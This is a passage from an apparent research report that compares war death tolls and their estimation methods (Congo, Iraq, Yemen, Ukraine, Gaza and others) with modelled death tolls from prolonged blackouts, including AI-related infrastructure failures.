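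Adding the Khartoum estimate to Uppsala's figure for 2025 gives nearly 100,000 violent deaths. The true number is probably higher, because this total leaves out the rest of the country in 2023 and 2024 and all deaths after 2025. ACLED had counted about 59,000 deaths in the entire war by April 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *A look at Sudan's brutal civil war by the numbers*. There is no reliable national estimate of the additional deaths from hunger and disease.

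### Russia's hidden losses

Estimates of the death toll from the war in Ukraine rose sharply in November 2026, after hackers published what they said were death records from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. The exiled Russian news outlets Mediazona and Meduza found about 490,000 registered military deaths in the records up to the end of September. Including deaths not yet registered and missing soldiers who had died, they estimated a total of more than 720,000, according to Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026).

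In May, the same outlets had estimated 352,000 Russian deaths by the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Russia has lost more than 350,000 soldiers, new estimate finds* (2026). At the average rate implied by the new estimate, nine more months of war would add only about 120,000 deaths, so most of the increase must come from better data, especially on the missing. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 soldiers reported missing since 2023 and found that fewer than a tenth were later confirmed alive, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). Drones often make it impossible to recover bodies, so a death can go unregistered for two years.

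The new estimate may be unreliable. Rosstat denies that the hackers succeeded, and the New York Times had not verified the records or the method, according to Fakti.bg's *NYT* (2026). But the Russian government has strong reasons to hide its losses, and 490,000 registered deaths is consistent with earlier estimates by Western intelligence agencies.

Ukraine's losses are also uncertain. In July 2026, CSIS put the country's military deaths at 125,000 to 150,000, while other sources cited by Fakti.bg put the dead and missing at more than 200,000. Together, the two armies have probably lost between 850,000 and 920,000 people. By early 2026, the United Nations had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine, and the true number is almost certainly higher.

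Uppsala's count for the same war is much lower, at 77,700 deaths on the Russian side in 2025, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The new estimate averages nearly 160,000 a year. Such a gap is likely because Uppsala's researchers use the lower number when they cannot tell which of two sources is more reliable. Pettersson says the true toll may exceed even Uppsala's high estimate but is very unlikely to be below its best estimate.

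### Ten wars

Historians estimate deaths in the World Wars by combining military records with censuses. For Vietnam, two research teams asked survivors which of their relatives had died. Charles Hirschman and colleagues estimated about one million war deaths between 1965 and 1975, while Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues estimated 3.8 million violent deaths, mostly between 1955 and 1975. Lacina and Gleditsch give 2.1 million.

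Estimates for three of the recent wars include indirect deaths. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 60 per cent of them indirect. For the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, researchers at Ghent University estimated 300,000 to 500,000 civilian deaths, and the African Union's mediator, Olusegun Obasanjo, later suggested a total of up to 600,000. Neither Tigray figure comes from a representative survey. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* estimated 5.4 million excess deaths, a figure other researchers strongly dispute.

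The Second World War ended with two nuclear attacks, which killed roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. That is at most 0.3 per cent of the war's deaths. The table treats the war as non-nuclear and excludes these deaths, which does not change the rounded total.

| War | Direct deaths | Direct and indirect deaths | Share of population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
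| First World War, 1914–1918 | 8.6 million soldiers, some from disease | 15–22 million | About 1% of the world | Correlates of War; historians |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 50–56 million | 70–85 million | 3–4% of the world | Historians |
| Korea, 1950–1953 | 1.25 million in battle | 2–3 million | 7–10% | Lacina and Gleditsch; historians |
| Vietnam, 1955–1975 | 1–3.8 million | No separate estimate | 2–10% | Hirschman; Obermeyer |
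| Iran–Iraq, 1980–1988 | 0.64–1.25 million | No reliable estimate | 1–2% | Lacina and Gleditsch; Correlates of War |
| Second Congo War, 1998–2002 | About 145,000 in battle, to 2001 | Up to 5.4 million by 2007, disputed | Up to 9% | Lacina and Gleditsch; Coghlan and colleagues |
| Tigray, 2020–2022 | More than 100,000 in battle | 300,000–600,000 | 5–10% of Tigray | Uppsala; Ghent; Obasanjo |
| Yemen, 2015–2021 | About 150,000 | 377,000 | About 1% | UNDP |
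| Russia–Ukraine, since 2022 | 850,000–920,000 soldiers | No reliable estimate | About 0.5% | Mediazona and Meduza; CSIS |
| Sudan, since 2023 | Probably more than 100,000 | No reliable estimate | At least 0.2% | Uppsala; Dahab et al. |

Each share is the death toll divided by the population of the countries where the war took place, or by the world population for the two World Wars. The Korean share is slightly too high because the death toll includes Chinese and other foreign soldiers.

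All ten qualify as major wars, but their order can change with the measure. Congo's war was one of the smallest in the table by battle deaths, but by the highest estimate of excess deaths, only the two World Wars were deadlier. A smaller war can also kill a larger share of a small population. Tigray may have lost a larger share of its people than the world did between 1939 and 1945, although the Soviet Union and Poland each lost more than a tenth of theirs in those years.

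### The dispute over Congo

In 2000, the New York Times described the Congo war as Africa's first world war and gave a death toll of 100,000. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, this national figure looked far too low because the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, had already estimated 12,000 excess deaths in a single health district. The IRC conducted five surveys between 2000 and 2007.

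The first two surveys covered only the five eastern provinces, where the fighting was worst, and the other three covered the whole country. For the last survey, the researchers chose 35 health districts, then 20 villages or streets in each district and 20 households in each of those, for a total of 14,000. Interviewers asked who lived in each household and who had been born or died since January 2006. When nobody was home, they went to the next nearest house.

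This survey found 2.2 deaths per thousand people per month. To estimate excess deaths, Coghlan and colleagues subtracted the rate they would have expected without the war:

E = (M − B) × P × t

Here E is the number of excess deaths, M is the measured monthly death rate, B is the expected or baseline rate, P is the population and t is the number of months. The IRC used the average for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.4 deaths per thousand people a month, as the baseline. Congo had not held a census for over 20 years, so the IRC took the median of ten population estimates, 59.9 million. Over 16 months, the rounded figures give about 770,000 excess deaths. The IRC calculated the east and west separately and got 727,000, with a range from 522,000 to 1.05 million.

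That range allows for errors in the survey and the population figure but not in the baseline. Researchers have proposed several baselines, and applying each to the last survey shows how much the estimate depends on which is used.

| Baseline, deaths per thousand per month | Where it comes from | Excess deaths, January 2006 to April 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's pre-war figure for Congo | 960,000 |
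| 1.3 | Congo's 1984 census | 860,000 |
| 1.4 | Average for sub-Saharan Africa, used by the IRC | 770,000 |
| 2.0 | Proposed by critics, from western Congo | 190,000 |

The critics, researchers at the Human Security Report Project in Canada, argued that Congo was near the bottom of the region on almost every measure of development, so its death rate would have been above average even in peacetime. When they recalculated the last three surveys with a higher baseline, the estimate fell from more than 2.8 million excess deaths to less than 900,000, according to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010). They also pointed out that if Congo's death rate settled at 2.0 per thousand per month for the next ten years, the IRC's method would add another 5.8 million excess deaths, while a baseline of 2.0 would add none.

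The IRC's defenders point out that its baseline was higher than either pre-war figure for Congo itself, and Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) sides with the IRC for this reason. The critics' baseline of 2.0 also has a weakness, because it comes from western Congo after the war had started. If the war had made people there poorer and sicker too, using that baseline would leave out some of the deaths the war caused. But the pre-war figures may be too low, because many deaths go unrecorded in a poor country with weak records. The two sides disagree about how many people would have died in Congo without the war, which no survey can measure.

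The baseline matters much less for the first two surveys. Their estimated death rate for the east was 5.4 per thousand per month, so raising the baseline from 1.5 to 2.0 would reduce the excess by only about 13 per cent. The critics objected instead that the districts in these surveys were not a representative sample. The IRC also found far higher rates of child deaths than a separate government-backed household survey, which showed a slow decline over the same period.

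Les Roberts, who worked on the early surveys, replied that the team worked carefully but "crudely", at great risk and on a tiny budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New study argues war deaths are often overestimated*. Some errors could also have made the IRC's figures too low. Interviewers could not visit the most dangerous areas, which excluded nearly a quarter of the eastern population in 2004, and when a whole family died, nobody was left to report the deaths.

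About 2.6 million of the 5.4 million deaths come from the period the first two surveys covered. If the higher baseline is right, the total falls to roughly 3 million if those surveys were accurate, or about 2 million if they overstated the excess by a factor of two. By these rough calculations, someone who accepts much of the criticism can still conclude that the war killed millions. Andrew Mack, who led the critics, conceded that no estimate was precise, according to HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports*.

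The IRC attributed 2.1 million of the deaths to the years after the formal peace deal of December 2002, including about 735,000 in a 20-month period that no survey covered. Less than a tenth of the deaths in the first four surveys were violent, and by 2006 and 2007 the proportion was 0.4 per cent. Malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malnutrition killed far more people, and almost half of the dead in the last survey were children under five.

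### A few wars cause most of the deaths

In the 1940s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that small wars are common and enormous ones are rare, but not nearly as rare as most people would expect. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this pattern in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War Project's battle deaths for 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, roughly half of the total, the data fit a power law:

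P = (7,000 / x)^0.53

Here P is the chance that a war that has passed 7,000 battle deaths will end with at least x. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies this chance by about 0.3. A war that has killed 100,000 soldiers therefore has about a 30 per cent chance of killing a million and a 9 per cent chance of killing ten million. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the average can be far from typical. The median war in Clauset's data killed fewer than 10,000 soldiers, but the project counts 28.4 million battle deaths in five wars: the two World Wars, Korea, Vietnam and Iran–Iraq. Even if the other 90 wars had killed nobody, the average would be about 300,000. Leaving out the Second World War would roughly halve the average.

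The average is also a poor guide to the future. With an exponent below 1, the formula has no finite average at all, because the rare giant wars are large enough to keep pushing the average up as more wars occur. Real wars have a limit, since they cannot kill more people than exist. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dealt with this problem in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They transformed each war's toll Y into a new number Z that has no upper limit:

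Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

L is the smallest toll in the data, H is the world's population and ln is the natural logarithm. For any war so far, Z is almost the same as Y. With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes about 73.4 million. But a war that killed half of humanity would have a Z of about 5 billion instead of 3.6 billion, and Z becomes infinite as Y approaches the whole population. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve to Z and converted the result back into deaths. They found that the true average was probably about three times the average of the wars in their data, because two thousand years of history is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

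That result depends on estimates of war deaths, which for ancient wars are often little more than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb tested how errors in the historical figures would affect their results, but nobody can test whether a curve fitted to past wars also describes a war several times deadlier than any of them.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), by Clauset and three conflict researchers, finds that very large wars usually involve fighting that intensifies over time. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. This may be why the deadliest wars in the project's data were between states.

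### Has the risk of a huge war fallen?

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either World War. The psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, argues that this "long peace" reflects a lasting decline in violence. If he is right, the World Wars are a poor guide to how many people a major war would kill now.

Clauset tested the idea by simulating long histories in which the risk and size of wars never changed. Periods as peaceful as the one since 1945 were fairly common. He concluded that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as clear statistical evidence of a change. He added that this did not make the peace unimportant or disprove the explanations for it. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he again found Richardson's patterns largely correct.

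The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in *Only the Dead* (2019). He separated how often countries go to war from how deadly wars become once they start. He found that the use of force became less common after the Cold War, but saw no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into huge ones. Cirillo and Taleb, in a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), also found that the risk of violent conflict had not been falling, and that the timing of large wars did not seem to depend on when the last one had ended.

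Very large wars are so rare that a real decline in how often they occur or how many people they kill would take many decades to show up in the data, so failing to detect a decline doesn't show that none occurred. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård studied wars of every size instead of only the largest ones, and found some evidence that wars between states became less deadly after about 1950. Nuclear weapons may have made the great powers more cautious, though a non-nuclear war between them could easily become nuclear.

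### As bad as which war?

"As bad as a major war" can therefore mean anything from 100,000 deaths, the lower limit used here, to the 70 to 85 million deaths of the Second World War. A disaster that killed 200,000 people would be worse than the least deadly major wars but would kill less than 0.3 per cent as many people as that war did.

The median major war is a better standard for comparison than the median or average of all wars between states. The median war between states has fewer than 10,000 battle deaths, which is far too few for a major war. The average is 300,000 or more, but it depends mostly on two wars, and hardly any war has a toll close to it. If Clauset's formula holds, half of the wars that kill at least 100,000 soldiers kill more than about 370,000. That figure leaves out civilians. In most of the wars in the table that have a separate estimate of total deaths, the total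 is at least twice the battle deaths, so a typical major war probably kills between several hundred thousand and a million people.

The worst war is the right comparison when a government is deciding how much to spend on preventing wars. The government has to consider the small chance of tens of millions of deaths, because rare wars of that size have caused most war deaths so far. The same would be true of infrastructure failures if their death tolls were also heavy-tailed, but no blackout on record has killed anywhere near 100,000 people, so there is much less evidence about how deadly the worst one could be.

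## What happens to civilians when war destroys power and water systems?

Wars provide most of the evidence on what happens when millions of people lose power and clean water for months, since very few peacetime outages last that long. But in Iraq, Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza, the people who lost these services also faced bombing, displacement or shortages of imported food. Researchers can estimate how many died from nonviolent causes, but it is much harder to estimate how many of them would have lived if the power had stayed on.

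### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that stopped most of Iraq's trade. Early in 1991, a US-led alliance bombed the country for six weeks. By the end, Iraq's power stations were producing less than 4 per cent of their pre-war output, according to Human Rights Watch. Iraqi engineers restored part of the supply within months, often by taking parts from wrecked plants.

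The loss of power made children ill by contaminating their drinking water. Treatment works could not pump or disinfect enough water, and when the pressure in a pipe drops, sewage can seep in through cracks. Sewage pumps also stopped, so untreated waste flowed into rivers that supplied drinking water downstream. The resulting diarrhoea was especially dangerous for malnourished children, and Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food. *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (CESR, 1991), by an international team of researchers, warned that Iraq desperately needed food, medicine and spare parts for its power, water and sewage systems.

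Members of the team also surveyed child deaths for *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio, Chase and colleagues, 1992). Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and asked women about every child born since January 1985, 16,076 children in all. After adjusting for age, the death rate among children was 3.2 times as high after the war began as before it (interval 2.8 to 3.7). That came to more than 46,900 excess deaths among children under five between January and August 1991.

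| Group of children | Death rate after the war began, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Under 1 month old | 1.8 |
| 1 to 11 months | 4.1 |
| 1 to 4 years | 3.8 |
| Baghdad | 1.7 |
| Central areas | 1.9 |
| South | 3.4 |
| North | 5.3 |

The pattern by age is consistent with dirty water and hunger having killed many of the children. The death rate rose least among newborns, who drink little water and mostly die of problems at birth. But the regional pattern suggests another cause. Deaths rose far less in Baghdad, which depended heavily on mains water and sewage pumps, than in the south and the Kurdish north, where the army's response to uprisings after the war drove huge numbers of people from their homes.

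If child deaths had risen everywhere only as much as they did in Baghdad, there would have been about 15,000 excess child deaths. That figure may be closer to the combined effect of lost services and sanctions, although Baghdad may have got power and food back sooner than other cities.

### The manipulated surveys

Later estimates of child deaths under sanctions were about ten times as high. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) argue in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* that the most influential of these estimates came from data that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged to get the sanctions lifted.

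Two researchers suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 Iraqi children, based on a small survey done in Baghdad in 1995 under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Iraqi government had supplied the interviewers. One of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi, had already described the wartime damage to Iraq's infrastructure and health services (Zaidi (1994), in *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance*). In 1997 she reported that teams with international supervisors had interviewed the same women again and could not confirm many of the deaths, some of which had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

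UNICEF ran a much larger survey in 1999. In the centre and south, where the government again supplied the interviewers, it found that deaths among children under five had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Tony Blair later used a similar death rate to defend the 2003 invasion, claiming the rate had since fallen to 40.

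There was some reason for caution about the death toll as early as 1999, when Garfield's *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* drew on 22 field studies and reported no agreement on how far deaths had risen. Garfield also noted that sustained increases in young children's mortality are extremely rare.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, national surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 asked women about all the children they had ever had. All three put the child death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand, with only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. The early results of the 2004 survey showed a rate so low that its organisers interviewed every household again, but the rate stayed low. The UN quietly revised its own figures, raising its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for the early 2000s from 57 years to 70.

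| Estimate | Is it affected by the manipulation? |
|---|---|
| 46,900 excess child deaths, January to August 1991 | No, but it is probably too high |
| 567,000 child deaths, from the 1995 Baghdad survey | Probably |
| 500,000 child deaths, from UNICEF's 1999 survey | Yes |
| UNICEF's 1999 results for the Kurdish north | Apparently not, since UNICEF supervised the survey there itself |

Dyson and Cetorelli think the 1991 survey understated deaths before the war and overstated deaths in 1991, partly because many children's dates of death were missing. The later surveys have a weakness too, because older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the campaign group GICJ, rejects the finding of manipulation. But anyone who defends the 1999 figures has to explain why three later surveys produced similar results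 that differ from those figures.

War and sanctions could have killed many children in Iraq even though the death rate stayed flat. Child mortality was falling quickly in neighbouring countries, and by 2010 to 2015 Iraq's rate was about twice theirs. If Iraq's rate would otherwise have dropped from 40 to 25 per thousand by the late 1990s, then with 700,000 births a year, about 10,000 more children died each year than would have otherwise. As in Congo, the toll depends on what would have happened without the war.

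An increase of just five deaths per thousand births would mean about 3,500 extra deaths in 1991, so the toll among children that year was probably between a few thousand and 46,900. Both figures are well below the forecast of a Harvard team that visited that spring, which predicted at least 170,000 deaths of young children within a year. Repairs probably helped keep deaths below that forecast, as did a rationing system the government had set up soon after the sanctions began.

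### Yemen's modelled toll

Yemen's public grid largely collapsed in 2015, after a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthi movement that had seized the capital. Many households bought solar panels, but wells, hospitals and sewage works still needed imported fuel, which was often scarce or unaffordable. The damage lasted for years. Yemen was already the poorest country in the region and imported most of its grain.

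*Assessing the Impact of War in Yemen* (Hanna, Bohl and Moyer, 2021) estimated for the UN Development Programme that the war would have caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021. Nearly 60 per cent of these deaths were indirect, from causes such as hunger, disease and unsafe water, and most of those who died this way were young children, according to Manila Bulletin's *Yemen war will reach 377,000 deaths by year's end* (2021).

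Nobody counted those deaths. Hanna and colleagues used International Futures, a computer model from the University of Denver that links a country's population, economy, health, education and infrastructure. For an earlier report, UNDP (2019), the modellers adjusted it to match what they knew of Yemen during the war and compared several scenarios, including one in which the war had never begun. The indirect toll is the difference between two simulated histories:

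I = W − C

W is the number of non-violent deaths in the model with the war, and C is the number without it. A small error in C can greatly change the estimate of indirect deaths. At a typical death rate of six per thousand a year, a population of 30 million would have about 1.26 million deaths in seven years of peace. If the model's figure for C were 10 per cent too low, its estimate of roughly 226,000 indirect deaths would include about 126,000, more than half, that the war did not cause.

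One of the report's best-known claims is that in 2021 the conflict killed a Yemeni child under five every nine minutes, or about 58,000 a year. Yemen has roughly a million births a year, and a 2013 national survey put the under-five death rate at 53 per thousand births, so the claim implies that the war roughly doubled child mortality. That is possible, but the Iraq case is a good reason to want a careful household survey before accepting it.

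The model also cannot show how many people died because pumps and hospitals had no power. The war closed ports and airports, drove people from their homes, wrecked the currency and left many public employees unpaid, so a family might have lost its clean water and its income in the same month.

Cholera had a clearer link to water and sewage. The epidemic began in late 2016 and surged in April 2017, when the rains came and the capital's sewage works had already stopped for lack of power. Anton Camacho and colleagues counted 1.1 million suspected cases and 2,385 deaths by March 2018. Even if the true number of deaths was several times higher, cholera accounted for only a small part of the modelled indirect toll. Only about one in 460 suspected patients died, partly because many of them probably had milder diseases and partly because treatment centres could save most people with clean fluids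 and salts. Without those centres, the outbreak would have been far deadlier.

### Ukraine's coldest winter

Ukraine's energy minister said that by January 2026 Russia had attacked every power plant in the country (Newsday, 2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants (UN Human Rights Office, *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes*, 2026). President Zelenskyy said in January that the country could generate 11 gigawatts but needed 18 (Reuters, *Ukrainians face tough weeks as Russia targets power sector during freeze*, 2026).

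At times, people in Ukraine had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. Hundreds of thousands also lost heating, many for weeks, while temperatures fell below −20°C in the coldest winter since 2010, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026).

Yet Kyiv officially recorded no deaths from power or heating outages. *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes two suspected cases, an 82-year-old man and an 88-year-old woman, but examiners attributed both deaths to chronic heart disease. The outages could still have contributed, because cold narrows blood vessels and makes blood clot more easily. A doctor quoted in the article said the risk peaks five or six days after severe cold and can last about 23 days.

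Official figures outside Kyiv are incomplete. UN investigators said Ukrainian authorities had recorded cold-related deaths, but The Straits Times' *Ukraine civilians face rough winter amid Russian infrastructure attacks* (2026) gives no number. In January, 1,469 people were hospitalized with frostbite or hypothermia, according to BEARR Trust's *Ukraine* (2026).

Al Jazeera's *In Ukraine, deaths from hypothermia rise as Russia attacks energy system* (2026) counted at least ten deaths from hypothermia in two western regions and suggested that the national total might be close to 200. Those regions have 2.1 million people, and applying the same death rate to the 30 million in government-controlled territory gives about 140. Neither number is a good measure of deaths caused by the attacks, because people freeze to death in ordinary Ukrainian winters too. By 21 December 2012, cold had already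 killed 83 people, most of them on the streets and only 15 at home, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2012). Al Jazeera also reported at least 18 deaths from carbon monoxide in 2026.

Death rates from peacetime blackouts suggest the real toll could be much higher. With the 2 gigawatts or so that it could import, Ukraine would still have been about 28 per cent short of power. If that shortage had lasted three months and affected 30 million people equally, they would have spent about 750 million person-days without power. At 9 deaths per million person-days, close to the rate in Spain and Puerto Rico, about 6,800 people would have died. Ukraine normally has about 120,000 deaths in three months, so this would be an increase of 5 or 6 per cent, large enough for a study of death registrations to detect. Until somebody publishes such a study, a toll in the thousands is plausible but unproven.

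### What kept Ukrainians alive

Repair crews prevented many deaths. Two attacks in January left 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating, but after weeks of work only about 700 still lacked it. However, hmh.news reports that more than 1,100 buildings were not expected to get central heating back that season. The European Union sent more than 11,000 generators and 7,000 transformers, according to the Czech news report *Rusko na frontě uvízlo, tak sáhlo po metodě Generála Armageddona* (Centrum.cz, 2026).

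Ukraine imported electricity and used rolling cuts to share out the limited supply. Yelena Hodarenko, who lived on the eighth floor of an unheated block in northern Kyiv, had power for one or two hours a day. Whenever it came on, she had enough time to heat water and fill plastic bottles to warm her bedridden husband's feet.

People could also go somewhere warmer. Aid workers and soldiers put up heated tents where residents could eat, charge their phones and sometimes sleep. Kyiv's mayor said on 22 January that 600,000 of the city's three million people had left, many for country houses with wood or coal stoves. Older and disabled people often could not leave, because a power cut might trap them in the lift.

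These measures did not restore what the attacks had destroyed. The UN Human Rights Office expected that Ukraine could not fully rebuild its generating capacity before the next winter, and the attacks had intensified again as the weather turned cold, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure amount to crimes against humanity* (2026). Ukraine has also attacked energy sites in Russia's Belgorod region, but Russia refused UN investigators access, so they could not examine the effects in detail.

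### What the Gaza studies can separate

Israel cut off Gaza's electricity supply after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and the territory's only power station ran out of fuel four days later. For most of the next two years, hospitals, wells and desalination plants relied on generators and solar panels. In July 2024, the charity Oxfam estimated that people each had less than five litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing.

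Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza around the start of 2025 and asked what had happened to every member. They estimated that by 5 January 2025 there had been 75,200 violent deaths, and 8,540 more deaths from other causes than expected in peacetime (interval 4,540 to 12,500). These indirect deaths were about a tenth of the total, compared with nearly 60 per cent in the model of Yemen.

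Other studies provide less evidence on indirect deaths. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared three lists of people who had died and used the overlap to estimate how many names were missing from all of them. They estimated 64,260 deaths by the end of June 2024, all from injuries. A letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* suggested that the war might eventually cause 186,000 deaths. That projection assumes four indirect deaths for every reported death, a ratio taken from other wars, so it cannot confirm that the ratio applies to Gaza.

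Even the household survey does not show which indirect deaths were caused by the loss of power and water, because Israeli attacks also destroyed hospitals, most people had to flee several times, and food was short. Violent and indirect deaths are also hard to separate. If a man with a shrapnel wound dies of an infection because the hospital has no clean water, his relatives will probably report a violent death. If one in twenty of the reported violent deaths happened this way, lost services would have contributed to about 3,800 deaths that were not counted as indirect.

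The survey also ended before some of the worst shortages. Israel blocked all supplies for more than two months starting in March 2025, and international food-security experts confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City that August. Deaths from long-term illness may continue for years after the October 2025 ceasefire.

### Why some tolls are higher than others

The table divides each toll by the total number of days that the whole population spent in the war, as if everyone had lost services throughout. The rates would be higher if it counted only people who lacked power or water.

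| War and period | Deaths | Million person-days in the war | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January to August 1991 | 46,900 children, violence included | 4,400 | 11 |
| Yemen, 2015 to 2021 | About 226,000 indirect, modelled | 74,000 | 3 |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 8,540 indirect | 1,000 | 9 |
| Ukraine, winter of 2025 to 2026 | No reliable estimate | 2,700 | Unknown |

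The rates for Iraq and Gaza are close to those in Spain and Puerto Rico, but the similarity is partly misleading because Gaza's population is so young. About half of its people are under 18, and before the war only about three in every thousand died each year, so nine extra deaths per million person-days roughly doubled the death rate. A long outage that doubled the death rate in an older country, where nine people per thousand die each year, would cause about 25 extra deaths per million person-days.

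Yemen has the lowest rate but by far the highest indirect toll, because its war lasted nearly seven years and affected 30 million people. Duration matters more than the share of equipment destroyed. Iraq briefly lost almost all its power generation, yet even the highest credible estimate of its child deaths in 1991 is about a fifth of Yemen's indirect toll.

Civilian survival also depends heavily on outside supplies. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) argues that embargoes harm health most when they are comprehensive and sudden, in countries that rely heavily on imports and are suffering other shocks. The same conditions make infrastructure damage deadlier. Ukraine had open land borders, neighbours with spare electricity and plenty of food, while in Gaza people could not leave and aid depended on Israeli permission. Aid that did get in could be very effective. After polio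 paralysed a baby in Gaza in 2024, the territory's first case in 25 years, health workers vaccinated more than half a million children within weeks.

Violence can prevent all these forms of help. Crews cannot repair a substation under fire, for example. War therefore overstates the harm to expect from a peacetime blackout of the same size. It may understate the harm in another respect, because all four populations could get at least some supplies from countries whose infrastructure still worked.

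### The overlap between war and infrastructure failure

A war's total death toll can be split into three parts:

T = V + S + O

V is the number of people killed by violence, S is the number who die because they have lost power, water, health care or other services, and O is the number who die from other indirect causes, such as disease in crowded camps. Almost all deaths from a peacetime infrastructure failure fall under S. A war's death toll also includes S, so comparing the two means comparing an infrastructure failure with a disaster that already includes a similar failure.

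No study of these four wars measures S separately. In Yemen, the model puts S and O together at about 226,000 deaths, so if the model is right, S can't be larger than that unless it also includes wounded people who might have lived with better care. S belongs in the war's toll because armies cause these deaths, just as they cause deaths from bombs. Adding the tolls of wars and AI-related collapses together would count some people twice. For example, if a government used AI to shut down an enemy's grid during a war, the resulting deaths would belong to both tolls.

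Even the number of violent deaths depends partly on infrastructure. UN investigators found that some older and disabled Ukrainians stayed upstairs during air raids because a power cut could trap them in the lift. If a missile then killed one of them, the death would be recorded only as violent.

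## How do the estimates for AI-related failures compare with wars?

At the death rate seen in Spain's 2025 blackout, the whole United States would have to lose power for about a month to reach 100,000 deaths, the lower limit for a major war. The toll could be far higher if the death rate rose during a long outage, but nobody knows how much it would rise.

### A ladder of blackouts

If the death rate stays constant, the formula for a blackout's toll shortens to

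D = N × T × r

N is the number of people who lose power, in millions, T is the average number of days they go without it, and r is still the death rate per million person-days. In Spain, r was about 9, with an interval from 1.5 to 16. The first row of the table uses the size and duration of GovAI's scenario for a $100 billion attack, which gives 100 × 7 × 9, or 6,300 deaths. The other rows are invented scenarios.

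| Blackout | Million person-days | Deaths if r is 9 | Deaths if r is 1.5 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people for a week | 700 | 6,300 | 1,050 to 11,200 |
| The same, with 5 million of them in extreme heat | 700 | 10,000 to 52,000 | 5,000 to 57,000 |
| 170 million people (half the US) for 90 days | 15,300 | 138,000 | 23,000 to 245,000 |
| 340 million people (all of the US) for a year | 124,100 | 1.1 million | 190,000 to 2 million |

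The assumption that r is constant is the most doubtful. The figures in the table are also based on the assumptions that everyone lacks power for the whole period and that the failure releases nothing that kills directly, such as the water behind a dam.

It also assumes that AI is responsible for the entire outage. If a storm would have blacked out half the country for 30 days anyway, and faulty AI tools extended the outage to 90 days, AI would account for about 92,000 of the 138,000 deaths. The AI-related deaths would then fall just short of the toll of a major war.

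The second row includes heat deaths in an area of 5 million people, about the population of metropolitan Phoenix. At the death rate that Stone and colleagues simulated for Phoenix, 46,000 of them would die. Dessler's more credible estimates imply 4,000 to 10,000 deaths, so 10,000 to 16,000 is a better guess for the week's total than 52,000. Even then, heat in one metropolitan area could kill about as many people as the loss of power would kill everywhere else, which is about 6,000.

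Other estimates from real blackouts would change these tolls by no more than a factor of 2.5. The estimate for Spain by García-García and colleagues would lower r to 7.8 and the toll of the week-long blackout to 5,500. Pooling Konstantinoudis and Riou's three-day estimates for Spain and Portugal gives an r of 7.5 and a toll of 5,300. Their estimate of 72 deaths for the whole week in Spain gives an r of 3.8 and a toll of about 2,700, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. The rate from Texas in 2021, about 22, gives a toll of 15,000.

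### If the death rate rises

A long national blackout could be much deadlier per day than Spain's, so the next table multiplies the Spanish rate by ten and by a hundred. At such high rates the simple formula counts too many deaths, because it treats people who have already died as if they were still at risk. This version counts only survivors:

D = N × (1 − e^(−rT))

N is now the number of people, e is about 2.718, and r is one person's daily risk written as a decimal, so 9 per million is 0.000009. The formula leaves out births and ordinary deaths.

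| Excess deaths per million survivors per day | Half the US for 90 days | All of the US for a year | Share of the US population who die in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 138,000 | 1.1 million | 0.3% |
| 90 | 1.4 million | 11 million | 3% |
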